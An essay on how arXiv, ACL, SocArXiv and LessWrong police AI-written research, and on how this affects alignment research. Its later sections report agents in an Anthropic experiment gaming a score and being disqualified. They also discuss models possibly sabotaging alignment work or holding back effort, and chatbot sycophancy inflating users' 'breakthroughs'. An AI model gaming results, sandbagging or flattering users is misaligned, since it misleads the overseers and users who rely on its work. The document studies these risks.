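Vouching for people works best for researchers who already have colleagues. An independent researcher with a sound paper may have no university address, no co-author on arXiv and no acquaintance who could endorse them. *Open Letter* (2026), posted in April by one such researcher, argues that the endorsement rule disproportionately excludes some groups. The researcher had asked arXiv for a disability accommodation and was told that it could not make exceptions. The letter proposes letting such authors submit provisionally while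 arXiv staff review the paper. That would be fairer, but it would return work to the staff whom the endorsement rule was meant to relieve.

Making sponsors more accountable would make this problem worse. Even if 90% of the strangers who ask an established author for an endorsement are good researchers, a purely self-interested author would refuse them all, because the author gains nothing from endorsing a good one and loses something from endorsing a bad one. A heavier penalty would make endorsements more reliable, but mainly by limiting them to people the endorser already knows. This makes arXiv's low stakes for endorsers easier to defend.

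Ghostty's system is easier for newcomers because they don't need to know anybody. A newcomer has to write a short description of a useful change, which a maintainer can judge in a minute or two. The maintainer has a reason to say yes because they benefit if the change turns out well. A research venue could copy this by asking newcomers for a paragraph on what they found and how they know. LessWrong's moderators already ask for something similar when they read a new user's first post.

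A model can write such a sample, which limits its value. Ghostty tells newcomers to write in their own voice, and LessWrong bans AI text from first posts. The ban is hardest on people who struggle to write English. When users asked about disabilities and second languages, LessWrong's moderators said they make no exceptions. They argued that a good reason for using a model doesn't improve the text, and that they have no time to investigate each person's reason.

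An exam like greCAPTCHA would also let a stranger show that they know their own work, without a sponsor or a polished writing sample. But three participants worried that it would be harder for people who read slowly or work in a second language, and one said that not being able to write an answer the way the question expects "doesn't mean that I don't know about the work". A spoken exam might suit some of these people better, and several participants wanted to discuss the questions with the examiner.

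## Limits, bans and closed categories

Vouching gives a venue someone to hold responsible for a paper, but moderators still have to decide what to do with each paper. They have about a minute for each one, so they need rules that are quick to apply.

### What a rule reacts to

Most moderation rules on AI writing react to one of three things:

- **Origin rules** react to who or what wrote the text. Both LessWrong and the NeurIPS position paper track have one, and both rely on a detector to enforce it.
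- **Checking rules** react to signs that nobody checked the text, such as a reference to a work that doesn't exist.
- **Quantity rules** react to how much a person submits, whatever it contains.

Only an origin rule requires the venue to establish that a machine wrote something. If a moderator finds that a cited paper doesn't exist, the author can't have read it, whether a model or a student invented the title. To enforce a quantity rule, the venue only has to count submissions. Wang and colleagues make this point about conferences that limit submissions, but add that such limits can make access less fair.

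The rules also fail in different ways. An origin rule can lead to errors about who wrote a text, and a checking rule can result in false alarms about odd references. For example, the software that ICLR used flagged papers whose non-English titles authors had translated into English. A quantity rule rarely leads to factual errors, but it applies equally to a breakthrough and a worthless paper.

An origin rule would exclude both versions of Ana's paper, but a checking rule would exclude only the version she never opened, which still contains the two false references. A quantity rule would allow either version if she hadn't submitted much else that month.

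arXiv has no general origin rule. It lets authors use AI as a research tool if they disclose it and the paper meets its usual standards. But between October 2025 and October 2026, besides requiring endorsements from newcomers, it closed a category, introduced a ban and capped submissions.

### Reviews and position papers in computer science

arXiv closed the category on 31 October 2025. According to *Attention Authors* (2025), its announcement, the computer science section would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. Authors have to supply proof, and arXiv will probably reject the paper without it. 404 Media quotes arXiv's explanation that language models had made papers fast and easy to write, especially papers with no new results, and that it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month.

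arXiv presented this as stricter enforcement of an old rule. As The Decoder reports, reviews and position papers were never among its official content types, but moderators had admitted them at their discretion. Ordinary research papers were unaffected, and arXiv said it might extend the practice to other fields if they had the same problem.

The measure works like a limit on the number of papers of one kind. arXiv chose that kind because it thought models were producing a lot of them. Moderators also don't have to judge whether a survey is good, because referees have already done so.

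arXiv gave no figures on how many reviews were AI-written, so Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, estimated them. They trained nothing new for the task. They had an existing language model sort computer science papers into reviews (including position papers) and other papers, based on titles and abstracts, after testing it on 200 papers they had labelled by hand. They then estimated the share of AI text in each group with Pangram and with the adjective-counting method that He and Bu used on journals. On papers from 2020 to 2022, the adjective method wrongly found AI text in 13.1% of reviews and 1.9% of other papers, so they corrected its later estimates for this. Pangram flagged none of the older papers.

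| Computer science papers on arXiv | Reviews and position papers | Other papers |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written, 2023–25, by adjectives | 21.4% | 14.0% |
| AI-written, 2023–25, by Pangram | 20.0% | 11.4% |
| AI-written, 2025, by Pangram | 43.3% | 23.3% |
| Estimated total, 2025 | 12,000 | 141,000 |
| Estimated AI-written, 2025 | 4,783 | 26,801 |

The percentages support arXiv's belief that reviews were more often AI-written than other papers. But refusing every review in 2025 would have kept out only about 15% of the AI-written papers, because there were far more papers of other kinds. It would also have kept out about three human-written reviews for every two AI-written ones.

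These counts are rough. Pangram checked a sample of 100 papers a month, which probably included only about a hundred reviews from 2025, so the 43.3% could easily be off by ten percentage points. The estimates are also based on abstracts, which people may be more willing to use a model for than the rest of the paper. When Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on the full text of papers with flagged abstracts, it flagged 59% of the ordinary papers and 51% of the reviews. Correcting for this would lower both counts, with a larger drop for reviews.

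A better defence of arXiv is that the study covers only papers that moderators had let through. Elazar and Antoniak asked for data on all submissions but couldn't get it. If moderators were already spending hours rejecting bad surveys, the posted papers would understate the work that surveys caused. Moderators' time also isn't the only consideration, since Lin and colleagues complained mainly that surveys bury newcomers in redundant overviews.

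Elazar and Antoniak suggest that arXiv may have been targeting the kind of paper that is easiest to generate, regardless of who wrote any given paper. They doubt this reason will last, because AI systems are getting better at writing ordinary research papers. Agents that run experiments and write up the results have weakened it further.

The rule also affects some subjects much more than others. Reviews and position papers made up 49.2% of arXiv's papers on computers and society, but 2.4% of those on computer vision. Among papers that a library database classed as safety research, the share was 59.7%. Elazar and Antoniak warn that arXiv could lose half of its papers on computers and society. That is an upper limit, because authors can still post a review after it passes peer review, though they would have to wait.

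Some of the refused papers have probably moved elsewhere. Stanford Libraries told the university's computer scientists that they could post reviews and position papers in its own repository and immediately get a DOI, a permanent identifier. arXiv kept growing after the closure, and monthly submissions passed 30,000 for the first time in March 2026. Elazar and Antoniak estimated that arXiv had been posting about 1,000 computer science reviews a month, so refusing all of them could have offset only a small part of the increase.

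### A year's ban for unchecked text

arXiv's next measure was a checking rule. On 14 May 2026, Thomas Dietterich announced on X that authors would be banned for a year if a submission contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they hadn't checked a model's output. 404 Media lists the examples Dietterich gave. One was hallucinated references. Another was a comment from the model to its user, such as an offer to revise a summary. In a third, the model had labelled the data in a table as illustrative and told the author to fill in the real numbers.

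Dietterich argued that if authors didn't check the output, "we can't trust anything in the paper". This is convincing for the table, because the author has submitted invented data, but less so for a single false reference in a paper whose experiments someone ran carefully. Even if the rest of the paper is sound, though, a ban can be a sensible way to make authors check their references.

arXiv uses an algorithm to pick out suspicious papers, and readers can report any that get through, according to CERN Courier. The software doesn't decide the case. The Next Web reports that a moderator has to find the evidence and the chair of the section has to confirm it before arXiv imposes a ban. Authors can appeal before the ban becomes final, according to TechSpot. arXiv's general guidance, *Appealing a moderation decision*, says that authors whose appeals fail get no detailed feedback and can't appeal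 again. If the same applies to bans, this matters less than it would for a detector's score, because an author can look up a reference and see whether it exists.

Accounts differ on what happens after the year is up. Dietterich said that a reputable peer-reviewed venue must first accept any later submission. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier that an author can ask for reinstatement and that arXiv requires peer-reviewed work only in some cases. He said arXiv typically lifts that restriction after three such papers.

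arXiv usually holds all co-authors responsible, provided they agreed to be listed. It makes an exception for collaborations with thousands of members. There it would leave the main penalty to the collaboration and might suspend only the person who submitted the paper.

In a post quoted by the economics blog Economist Writing Every Day, Sigurðsson said the extra penalty on top of rejection was largely meant to stop newcomers and bad actors from trying again and again. If arXiv only rejected the paper, the author could send another, and a moderator would have to look at that one too.

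The main criticism is that arXiv can't enforce the ban at scale. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity, told Times Higher Education that thousands of papers with hallucinated references would probably appear on arXiv each year, and that staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. If each case took an hour in total, 3,000 cases would take one person more than a year and a half of full-time work. Richardson added that if arXiv punished only a few authors, the rest would have little reason to change.

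This objection applies more strongly to authors who slip once than to those who submit repeatedly. Repeat submitters are more likely to be caught with each further paper, as is a sponsor who posts many unread drafts, so even patchy enforcement could remove many of the people Sigurðsson is worried about. It would do much less to reduce false references in general, because Zhao and colleagues found most of them in ordinary-looking papers that had only one or two each.

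Anna Abalkina, another integrity researcher, welcomed the ban because it was aimed mainly at paper mills and because the field has many rules but few ways to enforce them. But a mill could adapt by running its papers through a reference checker and deleting any leftover comments, without anyone reading the science. The Next Web points out that the rule also won't catch fabricated data or a fluent paper without substance.

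arXiv doesn't appear to have published how many authors it has banned, so nobody outside can tell whether Richardson was right. Submissions kept rising after the announcement, but the ban's success depends more on whether they contain fewer false references, and there is no public count of those since May. Sigurðsson expects arXiv's tools to date quickly as models improve and authors adapt. The difficulty, on this account, is less a shortage of tools than the work of testing and installing each one for a short useful life.

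### The papers ACL rejected after accepting them

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) applied a checking rule to papers it had already accepted. Sakai and colleagues had examined its conferences for hallucinated references. Reviewers for ACL's 2026 conference noticed many non-existent references, and the organisers rejected the submissions containing them, but over 100 papers with such references still passed peer review.

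The program chairs found these papers while checking the final versions for publication. Software flagged suspicious references, and the chairs and other senior organisers then confirmed by hand that the cited works didn't exist. In its statement, ACL said it would reject all of the papers, whether a person or a model had made up the references. It acknowledged that reviewers had put a lot of work into them and that some authors might already have booked travel.

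The association's executive later decided that the papers must go through the normal resubmission process, so their authors lost their places at the conference but could try again. This penalty is much lighter than arXiv's, which would bar the same authors from posting anything for a year.

Because ACL ran its check late, reviewers spent time assessing papers that the conference then threw out. ICLR ran a similar check during review, so it rejected papers that it hadn't yet accepted. The ACL chairs note that they could use an automated system at the final stage because the papers no longer had to be anonymous. That may explain why they hadn't run it sooner, but an earlier check with a tool that kept submissions confidential would have spared the reviewers that work.

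### Two submissions a month

On 1 October 2026, arXiv began limiting each person to two submissions per calendar month across all subjects. Rejected papers count towards the limit, but papers that a co-author submits don't. Each person can also have at most three active submissions at any time, a limit that dates from 2024, according to a summary by theHigherGeometer (2026) on the social network Mastodon. Revised versions have a separate limit of one a week after the fifth version.

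Moderators could already restrict people who submitted too much, but Gault reports that each moderator decided when to do so. Boboris calls the new limit a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use advanced AI.

Prachee Avasthi objects that the cap makes the pace of science depend on how many hours moderators have. In her view, the amount of research entering the record each month should depend on how much research people are doing, but arXiv is asking people who work faster with AI to slow down so that it can keep having a person look at every paper. She also thinks the people who work fastest are often the ones science most needs to share their work openly.

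arXiv's answer is in effect Dietterich's complaint that a few people submit many of the bad papers and delay everyone else's. If a good paper waits three weeks because moderators are busy with forty bad ones, moderators' hours are already setting the pace, and the cap decides who has to wait. Avasthi replies that if a few people are the problem, arXiv should restrict them and not everyone. But restricting them individually means that moderators have to identify them and defend each decision, while a cap finds heavy submitters automatically. How well it separates them from productive researchers depends on how many of each exceed two papers a month, which arXiv hasn't said.

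Avasthi's argument also overstates the cap's reach, because the cap applies to each submitter, not to arXiv as a whole. 20,182 people could have made all of September's 40,363 submissions without anyone exceeding the limit of two each. Many of the authors Avasthi worries about would face only a short delay. A lab that finishes three papers at once after two years can post two in October and the third on 1 November, or have another member submit the third.

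arXiv's treatment of rejected papers deserves more criticism. A mistaken rejection now uses up half of an author's monthly allowance, while a paper the author withdraws before it appears doesn't count. Avasthi expects this to make authors hold back anything unusual. arXiv counts rejections because they take moderators' time, and if it didn't, a mass submitter could keep sending papers until two got through. It could avoid much of the unfairness by restoring the slot when an author wins an appeal.

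People also disagree about what a preprint server is for. According to Avasthi, arXiv's guidance asks for complete, polished work, and arXiv hopes authors will send only their strongest papers. Avasthi would like people to post single figures, failed experiments and small changes to methods, because each could help another lab months before a full paper was ready. These fragments would be useful if readers could find the right ones, but moderators would have many more items to check, and arXiv already regards thin papers as part of the problem.

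Avasthi would replace the cap with something like a checking rule. Papers that link to their data, code and records of what AI tools did would go through quickly, and papers that readers would have to take entirely on trust would wait. Software would check whether the statistics can be recomputed from the data. This would suit Ana's study, whose sixty models leave plenty of files, better than theoretical work done by hand. Agents can also generate plausible data and logs. arXiv wants better tools too, so the practical dispute is mostly about what it should do until they exist. Avasthi reasonably complains that arXiv has given no criteria for lifting the cap.

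### How the cap falls on three submitters

If a physics collaboration with 300 members finishes ten papers in a month, five members can submit two each to stay within arXiv's cap, and every paper still goes up on time. Arranging this takes a few emails. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) predicted the day after the cap began that collaborations would divide submissions this way, and arXiv itself tells co-authors to coordinate who submits.

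A theorist who works alone and writes three papers a month is worse off. Over a year, they can submit 24 of their 36 papers, which leaves 12 waiting, or six months' allowance. A rejection makes the queue longer. If moderators hold two papers for several weeks, those papers presumably still count as active, so the theorist could submit only one more until arXiv decides on them. But if a student co-writes one of the three papers each month, the student can submit it and there is no queue. The cap is hardest on people who write a lot without co-authors.

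If someone has a model generate 40 papers a month and submits them all from one account, the cap cuts this to two. At ten minutes of staff and moderators' time per submission, the work falls from nearly seven hours to 20 minutes. To submit all 40, the person would need 20 accounts, and new ones would generally need an endorsement. That would stop many individuals, but a paper mill can use its customers' names. Avasthi points out that rotating submitters works as well for a mill as for an honest team.

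So the cap probably works against a lone mass submitter, hardly affects the collaboration, and delays the solitary theorist through no fault of their own. Whether the cap is worth that delay depends mainly on how many mass submitters work alone. Dietterich described mass submitters as a small share of authors but didn't say how many have helpers.

### The first month under the cap

arXiv received 42,152 submissions in October 2026, another record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 1,789 more than in September, a rise of 4.4%. Annual growth of 40% works out at about 2.8% a month, so there was no sign of a slowdown.

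The total didn't fall in the cap's first month, but the cap may still have had an effect, because submissions might have risen by more without it. Submissions also vary with the season and with conference deadlines, so one month's change is weak evidence either way. Some prolific authors may have passed papers to their co-authors to submit, which would leave the total unchanged.

Total submissions are also a poor measure of whether the cap achieved what arXiv wanted. If 500 people who each sent ten weak papers a month now sent two, and 4,000 new researchers each sent one good paper, the total would stay the same but moderators would have a much easier month. Better measures would be how long a typical paper waits, how many support tickets arXiv receives, and what share of submissions comes from its heaviest users. Wang and colleagues note that studies rarely track how people respond to a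 venue's new defence, but arXiv has the records to do this for the cap.

### SocArXiv's reliance on human judgement

In November 2025, SocArXiv, the social science server, stopped taking most new papers about AI, including tests of models and theories about AI's future, although it still accepted some empirical social science. Cohen (2026), its director, explains that the pause of about three months was meant to relieve moderators, encourage authors to go elsewhere and give the team time to write a policy.

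The resulting *AI Policy* (2026), dated 8 March, sets rules on both where content comes from and how authors check it. Authors may use AI to translate, copy-edit, take dictation or analyse data if they disclose it. They may not use generated text verbatim, invent human subjects' data or submit AI content that they haven't thoroughly reviewed. A false or implausible disclosure is grounds for rejection, and SocArXiv bans authors for fraud, plagiarism or repeated violations.

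The policy leaves the decision to moderators and lists warning signs. These include a grand theory with fanciful equations, a long account of methods with no results, and a paper broken into many short sections with bullet points. Moderators can put a suspicious paper on hold and move on to others that look more human. This deals with the delays arXiv complains about and doesn't limit how much anyone submits, but honest authors whose work looks machine-written will wait longer.

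SocArXiv also refuses some kinds of paper no matter who wrote them, including superficial theoretical syntheses and overviews that add nothing. Unlike arXiv's computer science section, it doesn't require review articles to pass peer review first. It can therefore accept a good survey before peer review, but a moderator has to read enough of the survey to tell that it is good.

Cohen says the team won't defer to automated systems or enter a technological arms race, and promises fairness but not an "algorithmically pure" policy. One reason is that models will probably learn any written rules and produce papers that follow them. Moderators who can reject a paper for seeming phony are harder to get past, but their decisions are also less predictable, and the experiment by Russell and colleagues suggests that people who rarely use language models for writing are bad at recognising AI-written prose.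 Appeals matter more at SocArXiv than under arXiv's ban, because a moderator who finds a paper phony may have no concrete evidence, such as a missing reference, to show its author.

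## Effects on alignment research

Much of what alignment researchers claim is harder to check than a hallucinated reference, which anyone can look up and find doesn't exist. Weak AI-written work could therefore lead the field to wrong conclusions as well as waste its time. But rules against AI-written work may also keep out good research, because models can now do some alignment research well.

### Which claims people can check

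In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" work, they check whether a score improved. In normal science, they also ask what an experiment means and can run more experiments to find out. In conceptual research, neither experiments nor formal proofs can settle the question in time, so people have to think about it and argue.

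Ana's project could involve all three kinds of work. Reducing how often her models refuse harmless requests is number-go-up work, and explaining why refusal training causes those refusals is normal science. It is a conceptual question for now whether refusal training would still restrain a system far more capable than its trainers, since nobody has such a system to test.

Carlsmith classifies research by how people can check an idea, not by how hard it was to think of. Relativity doesn't count as conceptual research in his sense, because physicists could test its predictions. Accounts of how an AI system might come to deceive its developers often count, as do attempts to define agency and overall arguments that a system is safe to release. He thinks people have a weak record of evaluating such work, and alignment researchers still disagree about which existing work is good.

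*Can we safely automate alignment research?* is more optimistic about experimental alignment research than about conceptual work, because experiments on language models are fast and researchers can look inside the models. It proposes having AI systems do a great deal of experimental research first, then using the results to find better ways of checking conceptual work. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether AI help makes those people better at spotting them. A commenter on the essay is more pessimistic, arguing that revenue can ultimately measure progress in AI capabilities, while alignment depends on fallible human judgement. The commenter undersells the experiments, but seems right that the final question of whether a system is safe depends on such judgement.

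In most sciences, failed experiments eventually expose wrong ideas. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that alignment researchers can't safely rely on this, because they may discover that a safety assessment was too optimistic only after someone has released a dangerous system. The paper also predicts that AI-written mistakes will be harder to spot than human ones. Developers train models on human approval, so the mistakes that remain tend to be those that people miss. Models may also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for, such as giving a test for deception a filename that reveals its purpose to the model being tested.

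Models are also starting to do research on how people should supervise models. Readers normally judge a paper partly by what they know about its author, and they assume that a colleague is at least trying to get the right answer. Carlsmith notes that this evidence is harder to get with an AI, and discusses whether a model might sabotage alignment research or hold back its best work. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even without sabotage, the field could reach convincing but wrong conclusions. In one scenario from *Anti-slop interventions*, a LessWrong discussion, a future model proposes inadequate safety measures so persuasively that they become the field's standard.

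Newcomers usually enter the field through forums, where a moderator has little time for a first post but can see whether it makes a clear claim. If the claim is conceptual, an expert might need days to decide whether it is right, and another expert might disagree.

### How a literature can come to repeat one model

Checking each paper carefully wouldn't be enough if many of the papers share a flaw. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that a new model isn't secretly pursuing its own goals. Suppose we start at even odds and each paper doubles the odds that the model is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds become 1,024 to 1, and the chance that the model is dangerous is about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on the same untested assumption, together they may give little more evidence than one paper, which would leave the chance of danger at about 33%.

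In *AI-Augmented Research* (2026), the economist Wolfgang Kuhle models mathematically how this could happen to a whole literature. One part of the model covers readers who look at papers themselves, and the other covers readers who ask an AI for a summary.

In the first part, a reader can ignore a paper, trust it or check it. An author's reputation, ρ, is the chance that their paper is correct. Using a correct paper brings the reader a benefit V, using a wrong one does damage D, and checking costs c. Checking is worthwhile when

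c/V ≤ ρ < 1 − c/D

With V = 1, D = 2 and c = 0.2, readers check authors whose reputation is between 0.2 and 0.9, ignore those below and trust those above. As papers become easier to write and more of them appear, readers have less attention for each, and c rises. At c = 0.5 they check only authors between 0.5 and 0.75. Once c reaches two-thirds, they check nobody and judge papers by the author's reputation alone, so they ignore unknown researchers and trust famous ones. This can reverse if AI reduces the effort of checking faster than the effort of writing, which is easier to imagine for proofs and code than for conceptual arguments.

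In the second part, readers ask an AI for the majority view on a yes-or-no question. The result depends on four quantities:

- s is the share of papers that adopt one AI's answer without any independent work.
- q is the chance that a carefully researched paper is correct, which Kuhle takes to be above one half.
- p is the chance that the AI's answer is correct, also above one half.
- r is the chance that an AI reviewer accepts a paper that disagrees with the AI's own answer. If nobody filters the papers, r = 1.

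When the AI is right, the majority is right too. When it is wrong, the only correct papers are careful ones that disagree with it. They make up (1 − s)q of what people submit, and a fraction r of them get through review. The incorrect papers, s + (1 − s)(1 − q) of the total, all get through because they agree with the reviewer. The correct papers are in the majority only if

s < 1 − 1/(q(1 + r))

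Below this threshold, a summary of a large literature is right even when the AI is wrong. Above it, the summary repeats the AI's answer, so it is right with probability p.

When some papers copy an AI's wrong answer, wrong papers outnumber correct ones once the share of copies passes a threshold. If the other papers are careful ones that are right 90% of the time, and there is no review, the threshold is 1 − 1/1.8, or 0.44. If an AI reviewer with the same wrong answer accepts only half of the papers that disagree with it, the threshold falls to 1 − 1/1.35, or 0.26. For example, if 30 of 100 papers copy the AI, 63 of the other 70 are right and 7 are wrong. Without review, correct papers outnumber wrong ones by 63 to 37. With the AI reviewer, only about 32 of the correct papers are accepted, along with all 37 wrong ones.

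The threshold is much lower on hard questions. If careful researchers are right only 60% of the time, which doesn't seem like an underestimate for conceptual alignment questions, the threshold is 0.17 without review. If a reviewer accepts half of the papers that disagree with the AI, the threshold is negative, which means the summary would repeat the AI's answer even if no author had copied it.

The calculation's most important assumption is that careful papers make independent mistakes. Alignment researchers read the same forums and often share starting assumptions, so a few hundred careful papers may provide only as much evidence as a much smaller number of independent ones. Kuhle also assumes that the summary counts every paper equally. A good summary would give more weight to an experiment than to an opinion, while one biased towards the AI's own view would go wrong at a lower value of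 s. Finally, the reviewer in the model is no more likely to accept a correct dissenting paper than an incorrect one. A reviewer who could tell them apart would do less damage, though this is hardest for conceptual papers.

Kuhle calls a paper "AI-written" if it takes its answer from the AI, whoever chose the words. By that definition, Ana's agent-written paper on her sixty models is independent evidence and Ben's reworded chatbot guess is not, so the share of posts that Pangram flags is a poor guide to s. If only half of the papers written with AI adopt the AI's answer and the rest report independent work, the 0.44 threshold rises to 0.89.

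Using models from different companies may help less than one would hope. Kuhle cites a comparison of more than 350 language models, which found that on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time.

To counter biased AI review, Kuhle proposes that summaries draw on an unrefereed preprint server, which keeps r at 1. He criticises arXiv for refusing computer science reviews and position papers until they have passed peer review, since this restores the reviewers' filter. That would affect alignment more than most subjects because so much of arXiv's safety research takes those forms. The forums remain open to such papers, and their moderators mostly screen for quality and wording, not agreement. But even an unfiltered record fails once s passes the upper threshold. Summaries would then have to give less weight to papers that copied the AI, which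 would require identifying those papers. With q = 0.9 and 70% of papers copying, each copy could count for at most about a third of a careful paper.

Kuhle's paper contains no data, and nobody seems to have estimated s for any question in alignment. The paper is most useful for showing that a literature can contain many good papers and still give a wrong overall picture.

### What people have seen on the forums

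The evidence from the forums is mostly about quality and includes few counts. One user searched LessWrong's page of rejected posts in 2026 and found that moderators had rejected about 12 posts by hand for AI writing in six months. The same user counted 507 accepted posts in February alone and concluded that such rejections were rare. But the site's software had made the vast majority of the rejections for AI writing, so the 12 manual rejections are very little evidence of how much AI text people submit.

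In an earlier exchange, a moderator linked to 12 posts from the previous 12 hours that they considered obviously AI-written, and said there had been more. Even 12 a day would be about 340 in four weeks, or two-thirds of the number of posts the site accepted that February. But the two figures come from different times, and neither is limited to alignment.

The moderator spent 5 to 15 minutes a day skimming and rejecting such posts, and challenged a critic to read all 12 and find the ones with merit. Reading a dozen posts a day properly, at ten minutes each, would take two hours. We therefore know that moderators thought the posts were bad, but we don't know how many good ideas they missed.

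Some weak AI-written posts get past readers. Raemon has seen clearly machine-written "slop" posts reach about 20 karma. Raemon also describes a user who offered an AI-written comment as a decent example, then agreed after pushback that it wasn't very meaningful. Another moderator worried that a popular post on the edge of the rules would make that amount of AI writing seem normal. These are impressions from people who read a great deal of the site, and they don't measure how often weak posts get through.

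A user commenting on *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* compared two of their comments from a single discussion. The one written with Claude's help had 13 upvotes, and the one they wrote alone had only their own upvote. Readers may have rewarded fluent prose, or Claude may have made a good idea understandable, since the user had trouble putting thoughts into ordinary language. Two comments are too few to establish which explanation is right.

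AI-written prose makes votes harder to interpret. One commenter argued that readers use good writing as a rough sign of good thinking, and would lose that sign if everybody's prose improved but their ideas didn't. Similarly, Kusumegi and colleagues found that complex prose in preprints stopped predicting publication once authors used a language model. The loss is worse for conceptual posts, because readers of experimental posts can at least look at the data.

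### People convinced of a breakthrough

Some newcomers arrive with a theory that a chatbot has told them is important. In September 2025, the LessWrong user eggsyntax wrote a guide for them, *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*. Typically, the person has had a long conversation with a model and has never published research in the field. The theory is often about physics, mathematics, AI or consciousness, and uses words such as "recursive", "emergent" and "coherence". The model may have told them that they aren't crazy, or that their doubts show how sound the idea is.

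LessWrong's moderators see this often enough to have a standard rejection reason for it, the "LLM sycophancy trap", where sycophancy means a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The post says the number of people affected has been increasing but gives no count. One commenter doubted that anyone capable of original research would be fooled. Another made what they called a wild guess that models had increased the number of people with imaginary breakthroughs perhaps tenfold.

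The guide's first test is to give the theory to a different model, with no memory of earlier conversations, and ask for a critical assessment without saying whose theory it is. The person should decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer. They shouldn't show the criticism to the original model, whose replies may well lead them to dismiss it. Next, they should state a specific hypothesis, record publicly what it predicts, and run an experiment that could prove it wrong. If the theory survives, they should write it up as briefly as possible and ask for feedback.

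The commenter Charlie Steiner objected that a lot of real science doesn't follow these steps. Some scientists build instruments or explain existing results, and leave the experiments to others. He would rather ask whether the person knows the state of the art and has done the hard work of making the idea useful to other scientists. eggsyntax agreed with most of this, but feared that people who had been fooled would think any exception applied to them.

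The objection is especially strong in alignment research. A newcomer with a theory of how future systems might deceive their developers may have no experiment to run, so the claims that are hardest to check can't be put to the most demanding test. The newcomer is left with a second model's opinion, which should help against simple flattery but is less useful if both models share a mistaken view of the subject.

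A reader who recognised themselves in the post said that the experts they contacted didn't reply, and that they didn't want to post their ideas publicly in case the ideas were good. They decided to write something for peer review, because reviewers would have to make an honest attempt to evaluate it. A forum that quickly rejects such a post may just move the work to a journal, where it takes up much more of an expert's time. eggsyntax also stressed that a model's involvement isn't in itself a reason to dismiss an idea.

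### The dispute over automated research

When LessWrong announced its marked blocks for AI text, one user argued that the policy would drive automated alignment research elsewhere. Researchers would have to produce a good result and then also persuade readers to look at something labelled as AI-written. The user thought a good result should be enough, especially since persuading readers takes different skills and the people best at automating research may not be well known on the site. The user also doubted that anyone would spend weeks guiding an agent through a study if the result got the same label as text from a careless prompt.

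A moderator replied that the rule covers writing, not research, and was sure that models had done a large part of the work behind one recent empirical post by an established researcher. For anything worth publishing, having an expert check the result and write it up would take relatively little extra work. The moderator also thought there was a more than 80% chance that useful automated alignment research would come first from AI companies, which have no trouble getting readers.

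This is a good answer for large projects, because someone who has spent thousands of dollars on computing can spare a few days to write up the results. It is weaker for small projects. If an agent can run a useful check overnight for $20, writing it up may be most of the work, and the researcher may not bother.

The moderator also cited the rejected posts and asked whether the site would be better with unmarked AI text. The user wanted moderators to filter by content, whereas the rejected posts show what would come in if LessWrong dropped its filter. To separate careful work from the rest, the user suggested that authors might give up karma to post, or that trusted users might have credit that they would overdraw by posting junk. The user thought it would be worth letting in some AI-written posts, perhaps up to 10%, to learn whether any were valuable. Such a trial could be small and would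 produce the evidence that both of them lacked.

Raemon thinks that more than three-quarters of LessWrong's users would be making a mistake if they let a model play a significant part in their writing, and that even good writers might damage their reasoning over the long term by doing so. Among new users, Raemon would trust only those who have written, or obviously could write, several posts that earn at least 100 karma. Another commenter agreed that writing something yourself shows you have put in work, and that using a model removes most of that evidence.

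There is little evidence on whether people's reasoning does get worse. The user with the 13 upvotes estimated that Claude did 40 to 50% of their thinking, which could mean that they depend on it or that it suits them. Another user said that separating their own words from Claude's helped them think clearly, which supports labelling whether or not Raemon is right about the harm. A proper test would follow people over months and compare their unaided reasoning.

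The moderators don't regard the rule as permanent. Raemon might change position once models write better. In the earlier exchange, the other moderator expected LessWrong to need another big change within a year or two, but thought that allowing unmarked AI text now would quickly destroy the site.

### Alignment results that agents produced

During the dispute, the moderator said that models couldn't yet produce automated alignment research, at least not cheaply enough to matter. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, published on 14 April 2026, makes this hard to maintain for some problems. It describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working on how a weak model can train a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. Their results were scored from 0, if the strong model only matches its weak teacher, to 1, if it does the best it could.

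Two human researchers spent seven days improving existing methods and scored 0.23. The agents then worked for five more days and scored 0.97. If the teacher gets 60% of answers right and the strong model could get 80%, these scores correspond to getting about 65% and 79% right. The agents' work cost about $18,000.

The agents' best method also worked on mathematics, where it scored 0.94, but less well on coding, where it scored 0.47. When Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Some agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and instructed the strong model to pick that answer. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries.

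Summaries of the result emphasised different parts. The headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* adds that the results vanished in production, which is a little strong for a single trial of one method. The OECD's incident monitor listed the experiment as an AI incident or hazard. The summary in its entry, *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026), is labelled as AI-generated. It gives the 97% figure and mentions the cheating but leaves out the production test, so someone who read only that summary would think the method more useful than it has proved so far.

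In August, Anthropic extended the approach to ten faults in models' behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy. This was the project mentioned earlier, in which agents post their scores to a shared forum. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the fault, without reducing the other abilities the team measured. The best methods also worked on larger models and on tests the agents hadn't seen.

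On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while proposals by six experienced researchers closed 20%. The comparison favors the agents, because they could test and revise their methods, with more than 150 attempts in one run, while the people had up to eight hours and no chance to revise. Anthropic says that Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human one, and doesn't treat the comparison as a direct contest.

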